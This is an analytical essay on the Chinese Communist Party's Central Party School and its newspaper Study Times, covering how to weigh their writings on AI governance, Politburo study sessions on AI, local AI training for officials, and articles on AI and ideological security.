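# The Central Party School of the Chinese Communist Party and its writing on AI governance

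## What the Central Party School is and whose views it publishes

The Central Party School in Beijing is the Chinese Communist Party's highest school for training cadres, meaning Party or state officials. It also researches Party theory, advises the leadership on policy and guides the lower Party schools in the provinces, cities and counties. It merged with the National Academy of Governance in 2018. Its newspaper, Study Times (学习时报), publishes the school's scholars and many outside authors.

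The school now covers artificial intelligence in its courses, its newspaper, Study Times, and its scholars' papers. Many of these texts are public, which makes them a natural source on how Chinese officials think about governing AI, but their writers differ greatly in standing. A speech by Xi Jinping to the Party schools sets the line for all the schools, while an article in Study Times may be the opinion of a university administrator with no post at the school.

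### What the school does

The Party opened its first schools in 1924, three years after its founding, according to an explainer that The Star (2026) reprinted from the South China Morning Post. According to Wikipedia's *Central Party School*, the central school dates to 1933, when the Party set up a Marx School of Communism in Ruijin, Jiangxi province. It closed when the Red Army left on the Long March, reopened in Shaanxi, moved to Beijing after the Party took the city in 1949, closed again during the Cultural Revolution, and reopened in March 1977. In March 2018 the leadership merged the National Academy of Governance into it and kept both names.

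The school works under regulations that the Party's Central Committee first issued in 2019 and revised in August 2025 (Xinhua, *CPC releases revised regulations for Party schools*, 2025). Under Article 2, as Guiyang Daily (2025) printed it, a Party school is the main channel for training cadres and Party members, a front for building Party theory, a research body in philosophy and the social sciences, and an important think tank.

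Training comes first, and the later articles, which China Youth Daily (2025) printed in full, describe it in detail. Officials whose posts the central leadership controls, and bureau-level officials, come to Beijing for refresher courses that normally last at least two months. County Party secretaries come for at least three weeks, and younger cadres for at least four months. The school reports its assessment of each student to the personnel departments, and Party committees must treat an official's training record as an important basis for appointment and promotion. A student who misses more than a seventh of the hours must withdraw.

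Officials at Party schools mostly study doctrine. At schools of city level and above, Party theory and "Party spirit" (which includes ideals, discipline and Party history) must fill at least 70 per cent of teaching hours each term. Practical skills, presumably including most of what officials learn about AI, are taught in the remaining hours. This part of the timetable changes with policy. The Star reported that the Central Party School recently added courses on rare earths and supply-chain security.

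Research at the school has two purposes that are in tension. Its scholars must investigate real problems and give the Party and government useful proposals. They must also concentrate on explaining Xi Jinping's doctrine, observe political discipline and keep in step with the Central Committee. Article 36 describes this combination as the unity of a firm political stand and scientific exploration. Article 40 also requires Party schools to use books, newspapers and new media to steer public thinking with the Party's ideology. A scholar at the school may therefore be advising the leadership or conveying the Party line, and readers can't tell which from the affiliation alone.

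Ideas the school adopts can spread widely because it is at the top of a network of roughly 2,700 Party schools, and the regulations direct it to guide their curricula, textbooks and research management.

### Why the presidency matters

Cai Qi became president in June 2026. Xinhua's *CPC Party school holds spring semester graduation ceremony* (2026) already gave him the title on 5 June. On 18 June the human resources ministry announced that he had replaced Chen Xi at the National Academy of Governance, according to Reuters' *China's Cai Qi cements spot as Xi confidant* (2026). Cai ranks fifth in the Party and sits on its seven-man top body, the Politburo Standing Committee. He also directs the Party's General Office, which in effect makes him Xi's chief of staff.

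Hu Jintao headed the school from 1993 to 2002 and Xi from 2007 to 2012, each while he was heir apparent. In *Why the new party academy role held by Xi Jinping's chief of staff…*, an explainer reprinted by The Star, Mai (2026) writes that for thirty years the post has gone either to a leader-in-waiting or to a chief ideologue. Recent appointments fit that pattern only loosely. Chen Xi was the Party's personnel chief when he took over in 2017, and he stayed on as the school's president after leaving the Politburo in 2022. Cai, at 70, looks more like a trusted manager than a successor. The clearer change is that the school is now closer to the top leadership. For nearly four years its president sat outside the Politburo, and now he is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee.

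Cai's first instructions were conventional, and the two Xinhua reports on them do not mention AI. In July he told the heads of Party schools to nurture talent, offer policy advice, and build training around high-quality development, social governance and the balance between development and security, according to *Senior CPC official urges Party schools to break new ground* (2026). In August he opened the autumn semester by urging officials to deepen their grasp of Party theory and put it into practice, according to *Officials urged to deepen theoretical grounding, enhance performance of duties* (2026).

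The school's staff, as well as its president, can be influential. Li Shulei, the propaganda chief, and Shi Taifeng, the personnel chief, are both members of the current Politburo. Each spent more than twenty years at the school, rose to vice-president, and worked under Xi when he ran it.

### Study Times

The school launched Study Times in September 1999 and publishes it on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. In 2016 its website said the newspaper's main readers were Party and government cadres at all levels and intellectuals in general, and called it the only newspaper in the Party devoted to study. The same page carried *传统文化是独特战略资源* ("Traditional culture is a unique strategic resource") (Hsiung, 2016), an extract from a book on Xi whose editor the newspaper identified as American.

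*Study Times* was once known for boldness but has since grown more conservative, according to Wikipedia. Deng Yuwen lost his job at the paper after he argued in the *Financial Times* that China should abandon North Korea. He has since accused the paper of promoting a cult of Xi. Deng has an obvious grievance, but the Hsiung extract partly supports his accusation, since it credits Xi with the temperament of a Confucian scholar and praises his poetry.

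Officials and Party members sometimes read Study Times because it is assigned to them. In May 2025 the propaganda department of Beijing Institute of Technology included a Study Times article in *深入贯彻中央八项规定精神学习教育专题学习材料（第3期）* (2025), a pack on the Party's rules against extravagance for the university's Party study groups. The pack opens with Xi's words, followed by the regulations on waste and then the Study Times article. The paper's editorial department signed the article, which was about a collection of Xi's remarks on Party conduct. Unsigned or collectively signed articles like this one are closer to the official line than anything the paper publishes under an individual's name.

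### Four kinds of text

**Leaders' speeches** carry the official line, meaning a position that the top leadership or a central Party document has stated. The best-known speech about the school is Xi's *习近平在全国党校工作会议上的讲话*, given to a national conference on Party schools in December 2015. He argued that Party schools must "bear the Party's surname", because a school that does not belong to the Party cannot do the job the Party gave it. The phrase is now a principle in Article 4 of the regulations. Leaders' statements usually pass into Party rules this way, but very few scholars' statements do.

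Beijing Institute of Technology's (2025) reading list for May 2025 ranked Xi's remarks on AI above scholars' articles. Staff and students had to read his remarks at the 25 April Politburo study session on AI, while scholars' articles on AI, including one that explained Xi's statements on the subject, were optional.

**Articles by the school's staff** often restate the party line for lower-level officials. In *Strengthening the CCP's "Ideological Work"*, Blanchette, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, introduced a translation of one such essay by Huang Xianghuai, a senior researcher at the school. Blanchette found that Huang stated very directly what the leadership wanted cadres to hear, and that he described the outside world in much darker terms than Beijing uses with foreigners. But staff sometimes depart from the party line. In 2008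 a group of researchers at the school published a plan for political reform that included freedom of the press, which the leadership has not adopted.

**Staff papers in other journals** carry the school's name in the byline, but outside editors choose them, usually for academic readers. Staff have more room to make their own arguments there, within limits. The regulations require teachers to observe political discipline wherever they publish, and employees who overstep can be dismissed, as Deng was over an article in a foreign newspaper.

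Study Times articles by outsiders are the easiest to mislabel. On 17 July 2026, the newspaper published *高校要在人工智能浪潮中勇立潮头* ("Universities should ride the crest of the AI wave"), an article about what universities should do with AI (Sun, 2026). Sun Litao is a vice-president of Southeast University. The article is not Party School scholarship, and citing it as the school's view of AI would misattribute it.

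Sun argues that universities, many of which now only buy and use AI, should help to invent it, define its uses and explore rules for it. He wants them to treat computing power as basic educational infrastructure, as they once treated laboratories and libraries, and to run more of it on Chinese-made hardware and software. He says each university should build one shared platform for models, data and security audits, so that departments do not each buy their own. He sees little point in universities repeating the work of building general-purpose large models. He thinks their advantages are specialist knowledge and the campus itself, which can serve as a testing ground because it has teaching, medical care, catering, finance and security in one place. Each application should then be assessed on how often people use it, what they think of it and what risks it brings. He also wants students in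 every subject to learn how AI works and what its limits are.

The title of Xi's remarks at the April 2025 session calls for self-reliance, a focus on applications, and "healthy and orderly" development. Sun's article has a section on self-reliant infrastructure and another on real applications, and near the end he asks for a "healthy and orderly" environment for AI on campus. He never mentions Xi or the session, but the outline is recognisably the same. He adds administrative details, including the shared platform, the advice against duplicating large models, and the tests of whether a system is useful.

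The official phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" can refer to state control of the technology, to human control of AI systems, or to both. Sun uses "controllable" infrastructure to mean domestic supply and the ability to manage one's own computing. He discusses ethics, data security and keeping humans in the leading role separately, in a closing passage. Translating the infrastructure passage as a call for "controllable AI" would wrongly present a procurement policy as a statement about AI safety.

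### How much weight to give them

There is good reason to treat the school's output as a guide to doctrine. Zhengzhou Evening News (2010) credited it with spreading several ideas that later shaped policy, including "practice is the sole criterion of truth", the slogan of the turn away from Maoism, and China's "peaceful rise". The article also reported that scholars from the school had lectured at five of the 57 Politburo study sessions since 2002, where the top leaders hear from experts. However, the article is admiring and its examples are old. Five of 57 is also a modest share for the Party's own academy, and many other institutions have had access to the leadership's discussions too.

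Western analysts have tried to make this sort of judgement systematic. CSIS publishes the criteria it uses to choose documents for its translation project, Interpret: China. The editors consider the affiliations and reputation of the author and publisher, and how widely the text is cited. They also ask whether it sheds light on the range of debate, whether it represents the official line or makes a new argument that might affect policy, and whether it is meant to signal a position to audiences at home or abroad. These criteria are useful, but they favour interesting documents, so a collection based on them will probably contain more new ideas than typical Party writing.

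A Center for Strategic Translation panel discussed "establishment intellectuals", scholars who work inside the system, often at research centres attached to ministries or Party agencies. Nadège Rolland of the National Bureau of Asian Research compared the Party's own statements to scripture and these scholars to the priests who interpret it. The leadership's language is often vague, and insiders fill in the detail. Rolland reads 50 or 100 papers on a subject to find recurring themes and terms, and does not much care whether Xi listens to a given scholar.

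Recurrence across a large number of texts answers the objection that a single professor's article proves nothing about policy, but the objection still holds when there are only a few texts. Recurrence is also ambiguous, because forty authors who use the same phrase may agree, or they may all have read the same speech.

Blanchette, also on the panel, thought foreigners make two opposite mistakes. Some assume that nobody in a one-party state says anything except what Xi says, which he called a tragic misreading. Others take one document out of context and translate it because it fits what they already believe about China. David Ownby, a historian who translates Chinese intellectuals, advised reading five texts on a topic before trusting your understanding of any of them. He gave the example of Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University. On 2 July 2021, the day after the Party's centenary celebrations,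 Yao published a long proposal to make Marxism Chinese through Confucianism. He did not mention Xi, and the Party had not been talking about Confucianism in this context. Ownby took the article as resistance of some sort. A reader who knew only that Yao worked at what Ownby said people call the government's "number one think tank" might well have taken the article for policy.

For a text on AI from the school or its newspaper, most of this comes down to five questions:

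- Who wrote it, and who employs the author? Sun's byline alone rules out reading his article as the school's research.
- What rank does the author hold? A member of the Standing Committee can set policy, and a researcher can only explain it or suggest changes.
- Where did it appear? An editorial-department article in Study Times, a signed article in the same paper and a paper in an outside journal carry different authority.
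- When did it appear? An article that follows a Politburo study session or a central document is often commentary on it, while one that comes earlier may be advice, or a test of opinion.
- What does it add to the leadership's words? Once the stock phrases are set aside, there may be a concrete proposal, a disagreement over priorities, or nothing at all.

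## Training officials to understand and use AI

China's top leaders have held two Politburo study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. At each one, Xi Jinping followed an expert's lecture with a speech setting out the Party's position. According to the scholar Yiyi Lu, the purposes of these meetings include sending signals to lower officials, building consensus at the top and getting policy carried out. Xi's remarks are therefore the obvious place to look for what Party schools should teach about AI. Both lecturers came from universities rather than the Central Party School.

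### The two Politburo sessions

Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the lecture on 31 October 2018. He also sat on the committee that advised the government on its 2017 national AI plan. Xi then spoke mainly about research, core technologies and industry, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), an English version of Xinhua's report. He also said that "leading cadres at all levels" had to study the frontier of science and technology, understand how AI develops, coordinate their work better and give AI more policy support.

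Xi also described how the state should use AI. He wanted AI systems suited to government services and decisions, pooled government data, more accurate prediction of what the public needs, smart cities, and more AI in public security. He spoke briefly about risk, asking for analysis and prevention of potential dangers, research on legal, ethical and social questions, and AI that was "secure, reliable, and controllable".

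Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the Politburo study session on 25 April 2025. Xi's speech, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), put self-reliance in chips and basic software near the top, followed by industrial applications. He called for AI education at every stage of schooling and AI literacy across society. The readout has no equivalent of the 2018 sentence about leading cadres and much less on AI in public administration, so the 2018 text remains the more direct instruction to officials.

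Xi went further on risk at the 2025 session. He called the risks and challenges of AI "unprecedented" and asked for systems of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. The readout does not define any of these systems or assign them to a ministry.

The AI safety organisation Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, called this one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in a high-level Chinese document until then. Gabriel Wagner, an affiliate of Concordia AI, and Jason Zhou, a senior research manager there, were more reserved in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists. They pointed out that China's 2021 AI ethics guidelines and the February 2025 revision of its national emergency plan already referred to similar mechanisms, and that Xi had named no particular technology or concrete risk scenario. They thought he had amplified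 the existing position on safety without changing its direction. In the same collection, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took Xi's directives as a sign that regulation was imminent. The wording alone doesn't show how fast rules would follow, and Wagner and Zhou had good reason to be cautious because China's standards bodies already had detailed work plans.

Analysts also disagreed about what the choice of lecturers meant. An anonymous writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, noted that both had spoken publicly about AI risk. Gao co-wrote a 2021 paper on security risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword. Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in the DigiChina forum that she saw little sign that the Politburo wanted to focus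 on the newest developments. She pointed out that Zheng's field is computer vision and pattern recognition, and that the readout mentions neither large language models nor AGI.

The lecturer is probably weak evidence for either reading. According to ChinaTalk, Party staff work with the chosen expert until the lecture fits the leader's priorities, and there can be three dress rehearsals. A lecturer in 2013 said he needed more than three months to prepare. Officials at such a session mostly hear what the leadership has already decided.

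### What the Central Party School teaches

Little public evidence shows how much of this reached classrooms at the Central Party School. In the speeches and interviews that Xinhua published in 2026, the school's leaders describe its teaching at some length but do not name a course, lecture series or textbook on AI. Those accounts do not show how many hours of AI teaching a visiting county secretary receives, who teaches it or whether it covers risk.

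Cai Qi gave his first instructions as president in speeches in July and August, and Xinhua's reports of them don't mention AI. The English reports are short, so their omission alone would mean little, but the fuller Chinese versions don't mention it either. The July speech listed training subjects, beginning with high-quality development, and the Chinese report adds to that list only a request for policy research on pressing practical needs.

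His August speech to new students was more doctrinal. Xinhua reported that he told them to see themselves first as students while at the school. He also asked officials to recognise rapid changes in the world accurately and respond to them, but he did not connect these changes to any technology.

The omission of AI from the July list is the more informative one, because Cai was naming subjects for practical training and could easily have included it. The list doesn't require Party schools to teach AI, but they can still do so under the heading of high-quality development, the leadership's term for growth that relies more on innovation and productivity than on volume. Officials often discuss AI in those terms, as in a lecture to the leaders of Jiangxi province in October 2026, described below.

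Xie Chuntao, the vice-president who runs the school day to day, said in an interview with Xinhua on 27 November 2026 that courses on the Party's current theory make up more than 80 per cent of the theory courses in the school's main classes. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 70 per cent rule for teaching hours, because it is a share of theory courses, not of the whole timetable.

Xie's plans for the school concern doctrine and discipline. The school will revise its syllabus on Xi Jinping's thought, update the accompanying textbooks and casebooks, and keep sending teachers to Fujian, Zhejiang and Shanghai, where Xi once worked. Students will continue to sit an open-book examination on Party rules. Xie quoted Xi's remark that theory, Party spirit and professional ability are inseparable parts of training, but spent nearly all of his time on the first two, partly because he was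 explaining a Central Committee decision on Party discipline. Still, the school's leaders do not include AI among the priorities they discuss in public.

### What local officials learn

Much more detail is available about AI training in the provinces and cities, mostly from short, favourable news items. Some are by contributing correspondents, who often work for the body they are writing about. The items are useful for learning what local authorities organised, but much less useful for judging how well it worked.

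Ma'anshan, an industrial city in Anhui province, is the best-documented example. Jiang Kunpeng (2026), a contributing correspondent for a newspaper on Party personnel work, described the programme in *安徽马鞍山开展机关干部人工智能教育培训* ("Ma'anshan, Anhui, runs AI education and training for government officials"). The city included AI in its five-year plan for training officials and issued separate measures on AI literacy. It wanted AI taught in the main classes at the municipal Party school, in specialist short courses, and in officials' online courses.

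The Party school added an "AI+" module to its main classes. "AI+" is the government's label for applying AI across industries and public services. Teaching is partly online and partly in person. The one course Jiang names is about "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology. The teachers include serving officials, Party school staff, university experts and heads of AI companies. Since 2025 the city has also sent more than 2,800 officials on field study at local sites, including a software park and a development called Turing Town.

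Other parts of the programme took place outside the school. Party committees studied AI in their regular theory sessions, and a WeChat account published lessons that reached an audience of 24,700, counting repeat visits. The city asked officials in departments such as science, planning and commerce to suggest uses for AI and collected more than 300 proposals. Jiang names two projects that went into operation, an AI upgrade at a large open-pit mine and smart-camera management at an industrial park. The city's Party personnel department then held a contest in AI skills for government work, in which more than 80 officials gave slide presentations and practical demonstrations.

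These figures all measure activity rather than learning. An official may learn a great deal or almost nothing from a visit to a software park. Jiang gives no test results, doesn't compare participants with officials who missed the training, and doesn't say how many of the 300 proposals were adopted. The contest comes closest to a test of skill, but Jiang reports no scores, and 80 contestants can't represent the 2,800 who went on field study.

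His main source, Zhao Yongchao, has an interest in praising the city's officials. Zhao manages the local arm of a computer-vision company, and the industrial park with the smart cameras bears the company's name. He says the officials understand the AI industry and are easy to deal with. His praise suggests that the city wants the training to produce officials who can attract AI companies and find customers for them. This evidence covers only one city and its municipal Party school, so it can't be used to describe the curriculum in Beijing.

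Similar programmes exist elsewhere. In Lianyungang, a port city in Jiangsu, the city and county Party schools have added AI to the teaching plans for their main classes, according to *江苏连云港抓实党员干部基本培训* (2026) ("Lianyungang, Jiangsu, takes basic training of Party members and officials seriously"), an article in the same newspaper. The byline looks like a pen name for the city's personnel department. Lianyungang has printed a handbook of general knowledge about AI and offers courses on local specialities such as medicine and e-commerce. At one class for younger cadres, nine students presented examples from their own work. One described a fish-farming ship on which AI controls water temperature, oxygen and feeding, so one person can run production.

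Lianyungang reports 39 special training sessions on AI that reached more than 31,000 Party members and officials. The average is about 800 people a session, which is far too many for a practical class. The city broadcasts some of its general training live from a main classroom to local ones, and many of those counted in the AI total probably just watched a lecture.

Fuzhou, the capital of Fujian, held an AI course for about 120 officials at its municipal Party school from 18 to 20 August 2026, as Zhu (2026) reported in *福州市人工智能专题培训班开班 120名干部集中“充电”* ("Fuzhou opens a special AI training class: 120 officials recharge"). The officials were responsible for AI in districts, counties and city departments. Professors from Xiamen University and specialists from technology companies taught them about large models, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and computing chips.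 The named teachers all came from outside the Party school. The students also practised making short videos with AI and using a workplace tool called WorkBuddy.

Higher-ranking officials may learn about AI outside the Party schools. On 20 October 2026 the leaders of Jiangxi attended a lecture on the "AI+" initiative by Zhou Bowen, director of the Pujiang Laboratory. *推进“人工智能+”行动赋能高质量发展* (2026) ("Advancing the 'AI+' initiative to support high-quality development"), a Jiangxi Daily report, listed members of the province's Party committee, legislature and government in the audience, while heads of departments, universities, state companies and cities followed by video. Zhou explained the central leadership's AI strategy and applied it to Jiangxi's industries. According to the newspaper's summary of their reactions, the officials said that general AI was developing quickly and changing how regions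 compete. This is more direct than anything about general AI in the 2025 Politburo readout.

All four local accounts are about using AI, mostly to develop industry. None mentions a lesson on technology monitoring, risk warning or emergency response, the mechanisms Xi asked for in April 2025, and none mentions data protection or the law. Short promotional articles leave out a lot, so some of these courses may well have covered such topics. But the local authorities chose to advertise companies, applications and attendance. That emphasis fairly reflects Xi's speech, which was mostly about development.

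### Research on AI as a tool of government

The school's e-government research centre also assesses digital government, meaning the use of data, online services and AI in public administration. The assessments concentrate on online services, a much older technology than the large models in Fuzhou's course. The assessments are still relevant to AI because Xi's 2018 proposal for a system that predicts what the public needs requires departments to digitise their work and share their data first.

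The centre compares the online services of provincial governments and major cities, using indicators it has revised over time. In slides titled *China Online Government Services Assessment*, Li Hongpeng explained the purpose by citing the State Council's plan for "Internet+ government services", whose goals for the end of 2020 included data-sharing between central departments and an integrated national platform. Because the centre starts from the government's own goals, its assessments are better suited to showing how far a province has carried out the plan than whether the plan was a good one.

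The centre's 2021 assessment, *省级政府和重点城市一体化政务服务能力（政务服务“好差评”）调查评估报告（2021）* ("Survey and assessment of integrated government services in provinces and major cities"), said the aim was to move from services people can use online to services they can use easily. Residents should be able to complete a task through one website, including from another province. Its preface called the pandemic a test of the national platform and credited the platform with helping to screen people, monitor the situation and reopen businesses.

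The centre found that the national platform had 809 million registered users by the end of 2020, more than half of China's population, and that in 30 provincial-level regions it included services down to village level, according to a summary on gov.cn, the central government's website. The centre also found that online services had progressed from giving information to handling tasks across regions and departments. Registration is a generous measure of success, because someone who signed up once during the pandemic counts the same as a weekly user.

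Figures like these also don't measure the problems that AI brings to administration. An official may accept a system's recommendation without checking it. Pooled records can leak, and such a leak does more damage than the loss of a single department's files. When an automated decision is wrong, the department that used the system, the company that built it and the official who approved the result may each blame the others. Measuring these problems would take different data, such as how often officials overrule a system, how many complaints succeed and who is held responsible for errors.

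The centre also translated the United Nations (2022) survey of e-government into Chinese, which gives officials an international benchmark alongside the domestic one. Unusually, it grades provincial governments at an institution that also trains their senior officials. This helps its indicators influence practice, and perhaps also gives it a reason to be tactful in its grading.

He Zhe, a professor in the school's department of national governance, commented on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in the journal *E-Government*. He (2025) predicted that people would one day draw on AI much as they draw on electricity, through a network available everywhere. Companies would compete to provide access at first, and common technical standards would gradually spread from firms to the whole country, producing a computing infrastructure with competing suppliers and uniform specifications. The analogy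 is open to question, since units of electricity are interchangeable while two AI models may give different answers to the same question.

His regulatory proposals cover where general-purpose AI may be used and what may connect to it. He regards access through brain interfaces and wearable devices as inevitable, and thinks people will certainly accept humanoid robots that run on large models. He worries more about connecting everything else, arguing that if a robot dog or even a tree could talk with people and was cleverer than they were, it would seriously challenge ordinary life and the social order. He wants lawmakers to consider such uses one at a time and proceed cautiously.

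Parts of this fit the official line. Xi also asked in April 2025 for national planning of computing infrastructure and faster work on laws and standards for AI applications. But He writes about building a society around general AI, a term absent from the Politburo readout, and his examples of risk are far more concrete than anything Xi is reported to have said. His case-by-case approach would let regulators respond to unforeseen uses, but it would leave them behind whenever new uses spread faster than they can write rules.

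## Study Times on AI, ideology and national security

While He Zhe worries about AI in daily life, three articles in Study Times discuss how AI affects who produces ideas, how they spread and whether they support the Party. All three draw on the holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观), Xi Jinping's doctrine that security covers politics, the economy, culture, technology and other fields, with political security first.

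### Why ideology counts as a security matter

Xi introduced the concept on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's National Security Commission. Translators also call it the "overall" or "total" national security outlook. In Xi's formula, the people's security is the aim, political security the fundamental principle, economic security the foundation, and military, cultural and societal security the guarantees.

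Tang Aijun explained where ideology fits in national security in a May 2019 essay, available in English as CSIS's *Ideological Security in the Framework of the Overall National Security Outlook*. CSIS's *Ideological Security as National Security* identifies him as an associate professor in the Central Party School's School of Marxism. According to CSIS, the essay first appeared in Socialism Studies, a journal sponsored by Central China Normal University. Although it is a staff member's paper in an outside journal, it is orthodox and quotes Xi throughout.

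Tang says the traditional view of security centred on political and military threats, mostly from abroad. In the 1990s the leadership added a "new view of security" based on mutual trust and cooperation, but that too concerned relations with other states. Xi's concept also covers domestic threats and extends to the economy, culture, society, science and technology, cyberspace, the environment and several other fields. The state is still the main thing to protect, although the people's security is the declared aim.

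Tang defines ideological security as a condition in which the state's dominant ideology is relatively free from internal and external threats, and the ability to keep it that way. Some Chinese scholars treat it as a branch of cultural security. Tang thinks this is wrong or at least incomplete, because ideology is also part of political security, whose core is the survival of the regime and the political system. He argues that a government needs people to believe its institutions suit the country, and that foreign opponents usually attack ideology first because it supplies that belief.

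Tang also offers three tests of whether an ideology is secure. It must perform its functions, such as guiding other currents of thought, mobilising people and criticising opponents. The main social classes and most of the public must identify with it. The ruling group must also control the institutions that produce and spread ideas. A government can pass the last test but fail the others, and Tang gives the example of China before 1978, when official theory formally kept its "absolute authority" but had become rigid and divorced from reality.

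He describes the external threat as Western promotion of "universal values" through free-market economics, electoral democracy and the claim that human rights come before sovereignty. At home, he worries about non-Marxist thought and a market economy that leads people to worship money. He wants a national strategy for ideological security, which he says China lacked, and Chinese theories that explain the country's development convincingly enough that people stop describing it in Western terms such as "authoritarianism".

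Sinopsis' *Safeguarding socialism*, a critical account from outside China, describes the whole doctrine as a pre-emptive defence of one-party rule. Tang's essay largely supports that reading, since he openly puts the regime at the centre. After the Party's 20th Congress, Chen Xiangyang argued in *What is the deeper significance of the phrase* that regime security had never been so central to the Party's long-term plans. His translators point out that he directs a research centre on the concept, funded by the Ministry of State Security and staffed by its officers. He therefore has a professional interest in the concept's importance.

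Tang does not discuss AI, but he says the platforms and vehicles that spread ideas can endanger an ideology, and these now include generative AI.

### Three articles on AI and ideas

Li Chunyan's article in Study Times was about reaching foreign audiences. Jane Cai reported on it for the South China Morning Post in *Beijing must harness AI to boost China’s image on the ‘global stage’*. Cai dated the article only to a Friday, but it came out after ChatGPT had become famous, probably in early 2024. She did not give Li's post, so it would be unsafe to call the article the school's own scholarship.

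Li expected AI-generated content to change international communication profoundly. Li thought that understanding and using the technology behind ChatGPT would affect China's overall strength and its "discourse right", or power to influence international discussion, and therefore urged propaganda officials to use such technology to "guide international discourse". Li also warned of "value defects" in AI-generated content, presumably answers that conflict with the Party's values, and wanted Chinese media to check content more strictly to compensate.

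Li almost certainly wanted officials to censor AI-generated content more carefully. Cai writes that Li wanted them to be "more cautious about censoring" it, which could be read as a call for less censorship, but according to the summary above her report, media should strengthen their scrutiny.

Zhao Weidong, the deputy head who runs the daily work of the Beijing Party committee's propaganda department, published a front-page article in Study Times on 28 November 2025. Zhao (2025), in *Seizing the Strategic Initiative in Utilizing Information Technology to Advance Cultural Construction*, argues that every major technology, from metal type to the internet, has changed how people make and spread culture, and that generative AI is now quickly doing the same. He warns that if China adapts too slowly, its cultural work may "lose its audience". He adds that Western culture is spreading faster because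 of its advantage in information technology, and calls this a real threat to China's cultural security.

Zhao worries mostly that China will fall behind, so he first calls for faster use of AI in creating and distributing culture, and warns officials against waiting. He also opposes leaving the technology to develop by itself, and insists on the Party's leadership over culture. *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* (Grey, 2025) quotes the passage that attracted attention abroad, in which Zhao asks for stronger "value guidance over algorithms". He says technology should help spread core socialist values and "positive energy", the Party's term for uplifting content, and improve public taste.

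Very little of this was new. As Cai also reported, Xi told Politburo members in 2019 to use AI in gathering, producing and distributing news, and to "harness algorithms" with mainstream values. That September the internet regulator published draft rules requiring recommendation systems to direct users to approved material on subjects such as Xi Jinping Thought and China's economic progress, according to The Star's *China’s Internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’* (2019). Zhao's talk of following the trend of information technology and building a strong culture by 2035 also matches Xi's essay *加快建设文化强国* (2025) ("Speed up the building of a culturally strong country"), which the Party journal Qiushi published in April 2025.

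Academics had already developed Xi's instruction about algorithms into a theory. One was Wan Xinrong, who teaches Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University. In *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径* ("Harnessing algorithms with mainstream values: motives, nature and practice", 2024), Wan is unusually frank, describing the policy as a way of governing through power and its purposes as leadership, management and control of discourse. Wan's remedies include regulation, better public understanding of algorithms and stronger industry ethics.

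Zhang Donggang, Party secretary of Renmin University of China, published *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* on the front page of Study Times on 25 May 2026. Zhang (2026) wants AI to help China build its own system of knowledge in philosophy and the social sciences, and wants those disciplines to guide AI in return. Tang had a similar aim in 2019, when he wanted Chinese theories to replace Western descriptions of China.

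Zhang is more specific than Li or Zhao about how AI would help. He says scholars have worked like craftsmen, each reading documents and doing fieldwork alone, with slow results and few readers. In his account, AI can search large bodies of literature, follow academic trends and monitor public opinion to suggest research topics, then translate the results and recommend them to suitable readers. It also creates new things to study, such as how people behave when algorithms influence them. Although his article begins from Marxist theory, he accepts that knowledge can "emerge" from large amounts of data, which he says challenges the traditional view that there is no knowledge without theory.

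Zhang would also use AI to judge scholarship. Algorithms could check papers for errors of form, estimate their originality and measure their influence, and a scholar's results could form an "academic growth file". He hopes this would end the habit of judging an article by the journal that printed it. But it might just as easily replace one crude measure with another, because a system that estimates originality from past papers could give low marks to work that departs from them, and scholars would learn to write to suit the system.

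Zhang himself warns that researchers may come to depend on algorithms and lose their independence, that generated text may erode originality, and that institutions with better technology may pull further ahead of the rest. His plan for automated evaluation could deepen the dependence on algorithms. To address these dangers, he argues that AI must serve the goal of an autonomous knowledge system, which needs coherence, scholarly depth and distinctive concepts that can influence debate in China and abroad.

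Li, Zhao and Zhang all want China to use more AI, and the dangers they describe come from what people do with it. Li and Zhao worry mainly about competition with foreign ideas, while Zhang worries about Chinese scholars' own habits. They would also apply political control at different stages. Li would have editors check the finished text, Zhao would put values into the systems that select what people see, and Zhang would start with the concepts scholars use. All three call in some form for distinctively Chinese ideas that can compete abroad, a demand that would make sense in Tang's framework even if AI did not exist.

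### Zhao's article and the Politburo session of November 2025

The Politburo held a study session on governing the "online ecosystem" in the afternoon of the same day that Study Times printed Zhao's article. Shi Jianzhong, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, gave the lecture. Xi then spoke, and Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) summarised his speech the next day.

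Most of the speech was about people and companies. Xi wanted closer guidance of online platforms, accounts run by individuals and the agencies that manage such accounts. He asked for more Party theory online, better work from the official media and a crackdown on businesses that profit from "online chaos". He also wanted officials to combine education, administrative permits and law. Xi mentioned AI in only one passage, saying that new technologies such as AI and big data bring both challenges and "supporting conditions" for governing the internet. He wanted officials to encourage new applications, regulate security by category and level of risk, and strengthen cybersecurity and data security.

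Grey wrote in the South African outlet The Common Sense that the Politburo had discussed how AI could monitor public opinion and let the state intervene before dissent grew, and that Zhao's article, published shortly afterwards, outlined the ideological framework for this. He predicted that credit scores, job searches and recommendation feeds would reward conformity.

Zhao's article was already in print when the session began, which counts against this account. He may have known what was coming, but he presents the article as a response to the Central Committee's Fourth Plenum and its goal for 2035. The readout doesn't support Grey's description of the session either. Xi did tell officials to use the internet to understand what people want, but Xinhua reports nothing about credit scores, job searches or monitoring by AI. Xinhua does not describe the members' discussion, so Grey's claim could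 be true, but he gives no source for it.

Zhao also lacks the rank to set national policy on AI, because he is a deputy head of a city department. His post managing propaganda in the capital is still substantial, and the article's place on the front page suggests that the editors valued it. Grey is right that the Party wants algorithms to promote its values, but the authority for that is Xi's 2019 instruction, which Zhao was applying to culture six years later.

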